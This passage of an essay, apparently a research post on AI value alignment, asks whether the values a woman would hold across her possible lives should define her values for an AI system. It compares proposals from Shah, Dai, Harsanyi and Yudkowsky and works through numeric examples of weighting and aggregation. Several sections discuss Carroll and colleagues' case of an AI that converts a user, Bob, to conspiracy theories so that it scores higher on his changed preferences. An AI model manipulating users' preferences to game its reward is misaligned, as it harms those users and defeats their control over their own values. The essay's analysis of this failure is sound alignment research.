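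He also doesn't want a simple majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might count for less than a strong and clear one held by 10%. Weighing preferences this way requires comparing how strongly different people hold them, which is the problem Harsanyi tried to solve.

### What people share because of evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a more recent proposal, defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved, including the moral intuitions that help people live in groups. The great majority of people share these preferences because they share the genes behind them. The proposal avoids predicting where anyone's values would lead, but its definition mostly does not settle disagreements between people.

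The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Almost everyone intuitively ranks human survival above extinction and fairness above unfairness, but these intuitions don't determine how much individual freedom to give up for the group. Many utility functions are consistent with such an ordering. Under the essay's proposal, an AI could use any of them, and societies could choose differently within that range.

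Upbringing can still enter the definition through a rule that people share. In the comments, the essay's author suggests that people who grew up when their society was in danger might consistently care more about social cohesion. If that tendency is an adaptation, human values would include the rule "if society was in danger during your formative years, weight cohesion more highly". Two women with opposite priorities could then have the same values under this definition, because the same rule produced both sets of priorities.

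Schwartz's surveys give the proposal some support, since people in most countries rank benevolence first and power last. But values can be shared without having evolved, because societies everywhere face some of the same practical problems. Genes can also make people's values differ, as the heritability of conformity and tradition shows. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, finds a related argument unconvincing as it stands because it overlooks the influence of culture. Its supporters reason that all humans should have similar utility functions because they belong to one species.

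Twin studies analyse differences between people, so they can't test the proposal's central claim, which is about what doesn't differ. The essay acknowledges that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories that are hard to check, and predicts that AI systems will do most of the research needed.

A critic in the comments objects that a definition of values should at least enable someone to make a decision. The objection is fair for disputes about freedom or redistribution, where the definition offers little guidance, but weaker for catastrophes. Learning only that it must not kill everyone and should avoid irreversible changes people might regret would already give an AI important guidance.

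Some evolved preferences now harm people, as a taste for sugar can. In these cases the essay falls back on extrapolation. It suggests asking what people would want if they knew more, had grown up farther together, and also "were more evolved", but perhaps without following that process to its end.

The same approach could apply to one woman's possible lives, but keeping only the preferences she would have in all of them would leave very little. Suppose that, on average across those lives, she values benevolence one standard deviation more than power, and that each value varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.77. She would then put benevolence above power in about 82% of her lives. Even with an average gap of two standard deviations, power would come first in about 3%. A usable rule would need a threshold below 100%, and evolutionary psychology doesn't supply one.

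### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | Held fixed | Varied | How the results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah: simulated settings | The person, apart from her memories | Surroundings and remembered past | One utility function fitted to all her behaviour |
| Shah: starting from the present | The person with all her real memories | Experiences from now on | One utility function |
| Dai: preferred lives | Her present wishes about how to live | Futures that fit those wishes | One utility function, learned only from those futures |
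| Manheim: distribution of values | The way experience changes values | People and their experiences | A distribution, perhaps with a search for gains by every standard |
| Harsanyi: shared function | The laws of psychology | Situation, genes, education and experience | A single scale of utility |
| Yudkowsky: extrapolated volition | People's minds as they are now | Knowledge, thought, self-improvement and time together | Action where wishes agree, open options where spread is large |
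| *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* | Evolved intuitions that people share | Societies and upbringings | A partial ordering that leaves most disagreements unranked |

The proposals by Dai and Yudkowsky and Shah's revised suggestion all begin with people as they are. The woman's belief that unborn life is sacred would therefore remain one of her values unless she would later give it up. The evolutionary definition would probably exclude it, because people disagree about it. Excluding it is an advantage if the belief is a mistake her parents taught her. But if it is a commitment she has thought about for thirty years, an AI that excluded it would ignore something she cares about more than most of the values she shares with everyone else.

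None of these proposals is designed to find out what a person would have valued, with her genes unchanged, after each upbringing she might realistically have had. Someone who knew Harsanyi's V could work this out for one upbringing at a time, but would still have to decide which upbringings to include and how likely each one was.

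## Whether the distribution should count as the person's values

Write v(g, h) for the values a person with genome g holds after life history h. This could be a list of how strongly she holds each of Schwartz's ten values, or a function that ranks every option an AI system might offer her. She has led only one life, h*, so her actual values are v(g, h*). The counterfactual distribution also covers the lives she didn't lead, and weights each by its probability:

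probability that she holds values V = sum of P(h | K) over every life h for which v(g, h) = V

K is whatever all the lives have in common, and P is the probability of each life. K always includes the genome, but what else it includes is an open question.

| K: what stays the same | Which lives count | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Genome only | Every life she could have led from birth | Parents, country, schools, friends, luck |
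| Genome and country | Every upbringing available in her country | Parents, schools, friends, luck |
| Genome and family | Every life with the parents who raised her | Friends, teachers, illnesses, luck |
| Her present self | Her actual life so far, with every way it might go on | Only the future |

People might use the distribution to define her values as the average, or the result of a vote, across the lives. They might instead use it as evidence about her actual values where she has said and done little to reveal them, or to test which of her values are fragile, meaning that a modest change to her life would have removed them. Only the first use changes what an AI system should aim at. In the other two, the system still aims at her actual values, v(g, h*), and the distribution helps it identify them or act on them with care.

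### Luck and manipulation

The definition is attractive mainly because it removes luck. If a woman opposes some policy only because one teacher impressed her at fifteen, it seems odd for a powerful AI system to act on that accident. An average across the lives she could have had weights the teacher's influence by the chance that she would meet him.

Averaging over a person's possible lives can also discount manipulation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates being shown them at −100 before the change and +100 afterwards. A system that uses only the converted Bob's rating will keep showing them. But if the system averages over Bob's possible lives, and he ends up converted in one in a hundred of them, the average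 rating is −98 (0.99 × −100 + 0.01 × 100), and the system stops.

This works only because Bob's conversion is rare. If every school in his country taught the conspiracy theory, and K held his country fixed, most of his other selves would believe it too. An AI assistant that nearly everyone used would likewise be present in nearly all of his lives. The method also discounts rare insights as much as rare delusions. If a woman turned against slavery in 1750 after hearing one unusual preacher, most of her other selves would not have heard him and would still have accepted slavery.

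The argument from luck also applies more widely than its supporters want, because nobody earns her genes either. It is doubtful whether genes are a less arbitrary source of values than parents. If luck is the objection, genes (g) should vary as well, but then everyone has the same distribution, and it contains no information about any particular person.

Averaging each person's values across their possible lives makes people look more alike than they are, even with the genome fixed. If genes account for 40% of the differences in some value within a country, people's averages across their possible lives there have a standard deviation of 0.63 (√0.40). Their measured scores have a standard deviation of 1, or about 0.88 after removing measurement error at a reliability of 0.77. If genes account for 23%, the Australian average, the standard deviation of people's averages is 0.48. A system that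 acted on these averages would treat devout people as less devout than they are, and atheists as less sceptical.

### The life she actually leads

Suppose the woman has a ten-year-old son. In almost all her other lives he was never born, so she doesn't care about him in particular there, and an average across the lives would give him almost no weight. A defender of the definition could describe her value more generally, as caring about her own children, whoever they are. That value is probably common across her lives, though in some of them she has no children and doesn't want any. The system would still have to look at her actual life to find out which child she means.

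The same problem arises with anything a person has built up over time. Someone who has spent twenty years restoring a chapel might have spent them collecting beetles if she'd had different friends. "Devotion to a craft" describes both lives, but an AI system guided only by that shared value would have no reason to save the chapel.

*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind this objection: the goals by which we judge how well a person's life goes must not be completely alien to her own. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* goes further and argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. If so, it does the woman no harm that she would have found her life in Sweden empty had she been raised in Pakistan.

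That argument is about well-being, but people value many things that have little to do with their own. If the woman wants tigers to survive or abortion to be illegal, how her life feels to her is not the issue. In such cases, her other selves' opinions might matter, if only as evidence that she has made a mistake.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry about combining the preferences of one person's past, present and future selves. It is unclear how much weight each should get, and treating them as separate parties ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. A woman's later selves at least live with the results of her earlier selves' decisions, as when she pays off a loan she took out at thirty. Her selves in other possible lives can't affect her at all, so it is harder still to see why their preferences should get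 any weight.

Her actual values are still open to criticism. A cult member has projects and commitments too, and may have given twenty years to them. But when we object to what the cult did to him, we usually point to the lies and isolation, and we would object just as much if he had been likely to join from birth.

### Which lives, and how likely

Anyone who still wants to use the definition has to choose K and P, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the woman supports some policy in 80% of her possible lives in Sweden and in 30% of those elsewhere. Without any change in her, she supports it in about 78% of all her possible lives if 19 in 20 of them are in Sweden, but in 31% if Sweden is one of 60 countries weighted equally.

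The chance that a child of Swedish parents grows up in Pakistan depends on when the lives begin to separate and on what could have gone differently at that point, that is, on K. So P cannot simply be the real chance of each life, because there is no single such chance. P could instead count countries equally, which is simple but gives Iceland as much weight as India. Weighting countries by population would put most of a Swede's possible lives in Asia.

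Counting only good upbringings is more appealing, since hardly anyone would want to include the selves whose parents beat them into obedience, but someone has to decide which upbringings are good. Devout parents may think a childhood without prayer is a deprived one, and secular parents may think the same of a childhood without open argument. We would therefore have to rely on contested values to construct the distribution that was supposed to tell us what the woman values.

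Carroll and colleagues notice something similar about Bob. If we keep the numbers in the example but change the story so that, for instance, a good education is what changes him, the influence can start to look desirable. We can't tell from the mathematics alone which self's judgement should count.

### Adding up selves who disagree

Suppose we could agree on K and P, and that three selves represented all the woman's possible lives. Her actual self has a probability of 0.5 and prefers option X to option Y by 2 points. The second self has a probability of 0.3 and prefers Y by 1 point, and the third has a probability of 0.2 and prefers Y by 5. The weighted average favors Y by 0.3 points. A system that used this average would choose Y although the woman herself prefers X, mainly because of the third self, which has a one-in-five chance of existing.

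The table shows how easily the result changes. Each entry is a self's weight multiplied by its preference, and a positive total favours X.

| Method | First self | Second self | Third self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | +1.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 (Y) |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | +1.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.4 (X) |
| First weights, each preference counted as +1 or −1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 (tie) |
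| First weights, third self's units halved | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 (X) |
| First weights, preferences divided by each self's range | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 (X) |
| The same, after adding an option Z | +0.125 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.075 (Y) |

Moving a tenth of the probability from the third self to the first would make X win, and nobody can estimate the chances of unlived lives that precisely.

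Better estimates wouldn't remove the difficulty with units. Choices between gambles can show that one self prefers X to Y twice as strongly as she prefers Y to something else, but not that her preference is stronger than another self's. Halving all the third self's numbers wouldn't change any choice she would make, but it would make X win. Broome's example of comfort and excitement had the same problem.

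The selves' preferences can be put on a common scale by dividing each self's preferences by the widest gap she sees between any two of the available options. Suppose those gaps are 4, 2 and 20. The preferences become +0.5, −0.5 and −0.25, and X wins narrowly. Now add an option Z that the first self loathes, so that her widest gap grows from 4 to 8. Her scaled preference for X over Y shrinks to +0.25, and Y wins, even though nobody would have chosen Z.

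Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, face the same choice when they measure how far one person's short-term wants conflict with her long-term commitments. They suggest comparing suitably normalised utilities if their sizes are meaningful, and counting how often the rankings disagree if only the rankings can be trusted. Counting disagreements avoids the problem of units but, like the tie in the table, ignores how much anything matters to anyone.

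Economists have long faced this problem when comparing different people, and Adler writes that welfare economics still has no clear, agreed solution. Versions of one woman have the same genes and perhaps similar capacities for pleasure and pain, which could help with comparing how happy two selves would be. These similarities are less useful for comparing how much one cares about God with how much another cares about the rainforest.

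The possible selves could also bargain. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky calls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament the best model yet offered for handling a spread of possible selves. A delegate who cared intensely about X and Y could give up votes on other matters to get her way on them, so the strength of her preference would count without a common unit to measure it. Another commenter asks why a parliament should settle comparisons within one person when few people accept one as the final answer to comparisons between people. This is a good question, because a parliament's decisions depend on its voting rules and on what else is on the agenda.

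### Better-informed selves

One could put all the weight on the lives in which the woman sees things most clearly, instead of averaging across ordinary lives. This approach, called idealisation, defines her values as what she would want under improved conditions, such as fuller information. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies the approach to everyone collectively.

Idealisation, which takes a person's values to be what an improved version of her would want, is plausible when the improvement is small. A man who wants to drink what he thinks is gin doesn't want to drink it if it is petrol. Idealisation is less plausible when the ideal self has to know what every possible life is like. One objection in Norlin's (1995) review of a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati is that a person may not care about what her ideal self cares about. For example, a blunt woman's ideal self needs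 empathy to understand how her bluntness hurts her friends, but if the woman has little empathy, her ideal self's wishes may not move her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. A life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful obtuseness would each change the tastes by which one judged them. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no standpoint of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the problem is hard, and that her arguments don't apply to views that ask only for all the information a person is capable of taking in.

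The philosopher David Sobel made a related argument in 1994, which *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs. An adviser who hasn't lived a life lacks knowledge that only living it can provide. An adviser who lives all the lives in turn is changed by the earlier ones, and so doesn't experience the later ones as the woman would. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, its verdicts may differ from one life to another, and something else has to decide between them. Migrants come closest to having led two lives, and they illustrate the problem of order. A woman who moved from Poland to Britain at thirty knows both countries, but growing up in Poland has shaped how she experiences Britain.

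According to the reconstruction, Sobel's argument assumes that the adviser must never be wrong, a standard no moral system could meet. An adviser who is wiser than the woman but sometimes wrong could still be worth listening to. This is a good reply if the adviser provides evidence about what she values, but a poor one if the adviser's verdict defines what she values, because then the verdict cannot be wrong.

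The philosopher David Enoch makes this point with the example of a watch, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of the reconstruction. We keep the battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no such reason to care about the battery. Similarly, a counterfactual distribution drawn from more lives may better show what the woman values. But if the distribution is what makes something her value, it is unclear why one drawn from a thousand lives should be better than one drawn from a single life.

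Yudkowsky's own example suggests a different role for possible selves. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason for an AI to give it to him. He would rather judge his possible selves by his present values, including how much he cares whether those selves get what they want. The addict's craving then counts only as information about what heroin does to people.

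*Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) objects that idealising a person produces many different versions of them. Horne imagines Greenie, who wants friends, health and interesting work, and above all to protect the environment. One fully informed version of her becomes a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, another a green investment banker in Brussels, and another a violent eco-terrorist. All of them developed from the values she has now, but some find each other repulsive, and there is no neutral perspective from which to rank them.

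Horne considers settling the matter by something like democracy or trusteeship, but concludes that Greenie's actual self is free to choose which ideal self has authority over her. An ideal self therefore has only the authority she grants it, even though her actual self's limitations were the reason for idealising. The alternatives are worse. Someone has to decide whether she becomes better informed by reading, by living other lives or by arguing with copies of herself, and in what order. Facts about the world don't settle that. If her present attitudes settle it, nothing checks those attitudes, and if her improved attitudes do, she has to know already which improvement to trust.

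The same is true of the counterfactual distribution. A woman who has left a strict sect might well ask an AI system to give weight to what she would have thought if she had grown up outside it. In that case she has chosen K herself, for a reason, and the system would be acting on her actual values by doing as she asks. Without such a request, it is hard to see why the values she would have had in other lives should override the ones she has.

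This leaves some people uncorrected, because a loyal member of the sect would presumably grant authority only to versions of himself who had stayed in it. Other people may still have good reasons to protect him, or to protect his children from him. Those reasons would concern his welfare or his children's, and it would be misleading to present them as what he really wants.

### Lives still to come

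Holding her present self fixed avoids several of these problems. Her son exists in every life being considered, and nobody has to decide how likely she was to grow up in Pakistan. Shah preferred this starting point in his exchange with Dai. But an AI system can affect which of these lives she goes on to lead, so the probabilities are P(h | K, a), where a is what the system does. A system rewarded for satisfying her future values can earn its reward by making those values easier to satisfy.

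In Bob's case, the system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, because he still dislikes it. It gains 100 for each later one, because his preferences have changed. After three steps the system is 100 points ahead (−100 + 100 + 100), so converting him raises its score over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for a system whose user's preferences can change, and find a fault in each.

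| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her self at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Her final self | Any change succeeds if she ends up approving of it |
| Her initial self | The system may lock in values she would have outgrown |
| The selves she would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping her to improve on them |
| Her self at each moment, with no influence on her values allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
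| Her self at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The system ignores later harm, as with clickbait |
| One self chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| Every self she could become, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Serving a person's initial self can go badly even without any manipulation. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will come to hate it. A system that served his initial self would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

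The requirement that every reachable self do at least as well as under inaction is the most cautious of the eight. Its drawback in the worked example with three selves is that the system can't change the outcome that inaction would bring. It can't switch from Y to X, because the second and third selves would do worse, or from X to Y, because the first self would do worse.

A baseline without the system is also hard to define. Advertisers, friends and other people's AI systems would still change the woman's values, and those changes would be no better than the ones her own assistant might cause. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised. So it isn't obvious whether her "natural" development includes social media.

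Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and propose to limit it. A system could try to improve a person's life only within set limits on how far it shifts her preferences and beliefs, how much conflict it creates among them, and how dissatisfied she would be on looking back. Satisfaction on looking back isn't a sufficient test, because the converted Bob would be delighted. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the limits on influence, and someone has to decide how much influence is too much. That is still a judgement about values, but it is more manageable than choosing the correct self.

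Personalisation doesn't solve the problem either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant which targets its user's currently inferred preferences assumes those preferences won't change, much as a fixed list of rules does. It also discusses a feedback loop in which a system's recommendations enter its later training data and make its users more alike. A distribution estimated from such data would be too narrow. The system might then treat a preference as robust because nearly everyone had it, even though its own recommendations had made that preference common.

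### Where evidence about other lives can help

Twin and migrant studies examine where values come from, so they can't show that the values a person would have held in other lives ought to define her values. They are more informative about using the distribution as evidence and as a test.

A system that has seen little of her can use the distribution as evidence for guessing v(g, h*). K should then include everything the system knows about her life, whereas under the argument from luck it should include as little of her life as possible. There is also a right choice of P for this purpose, or at least better and worse ones, because researchers can check the guesses against what she later says and does.

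*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) addresses the problem that people care about far more than their behaviour reveals. Most of us, for example, have never had the chance to show that we don't want a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring such values from more basic ones. Nearly everyone wants to stay healthy, so nearly everyone would want the scorpion gone. This kind of inference hardly depends on which life a person has led. It is less help in predicting whether someone would give up some freedom for more equality, because a system needs to know more about that particular person.

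Her background provides only a little information about her values. By Smith and Bond's figures for how much countries differ, knowing where she lives reduces the standard deviation of a guess by only 3 to 14%. Her history as a migrant can improve the guess a little. Recent immigrants to Western Europe were on average less accepting of gay people than natives were, so a system told only that she had recently arrived should guess that she is slightly less accepting than a native. It should drop that guess promptly once she says what she thinks, because keeping it would be stereotyping her.

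Even her own answers vary, so they need interpreting. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some people seemed to simplify their method, for example by considering fewer facts about each patient. Others seemed to answer more randomly.

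Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average or none of these. Kiley and Vaisey's two models suggest a partial answer, which is to follow the average if a woman's view is settled and the latest answer if she has changed her mind. But she may have switched to a simpler method of choosing because she reflected or because she got bored, and a system couldn't tell which from her choices alone, so it would have to ask her.

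When the distribution is used as a test, its results depend on the choice of K, which is an advantage here. Adoption studies vary the family, migration studies vary the country, and panel studies show how much the same people change over time. An American's choice of party seems fragile with respect to family, while the strength of her party loyalty seems less so. Broad priorities such as security or benevolence seem fairly robust to a change of family within one country. In Mizoram, some applicants became more opposed to redistribution after little more than an offer of help to work abroad, which suggests that opinions on redistribution can be fragile even in adults.

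These results are about groups, and nobody can yet measure how fragile a value is in a particular woman. But a system can use the studies to decide where to be careful. If she asks for something that can't be undone, and her request depends on a kind of attitude that often changes with family or country, the system could check how she came to hold it, show her the best arguments on the other side, or suggest a reversible version first. If she still holds the attitude after that, the system shouldn't give it less weight.

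This kind of care will matter most for far-reaching decisions. *CEV*, a short essay on Yudkowsky's proposal, observes that a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, yet would design very different worlds if they had complete power. The same may be true of one woman's possible selves. They would probably agree about the scorpion and about most of what she asks an assistant to do in an ordinary week, but an AI system powerful enough to reshape her society would be acting on the values they disagree about most.
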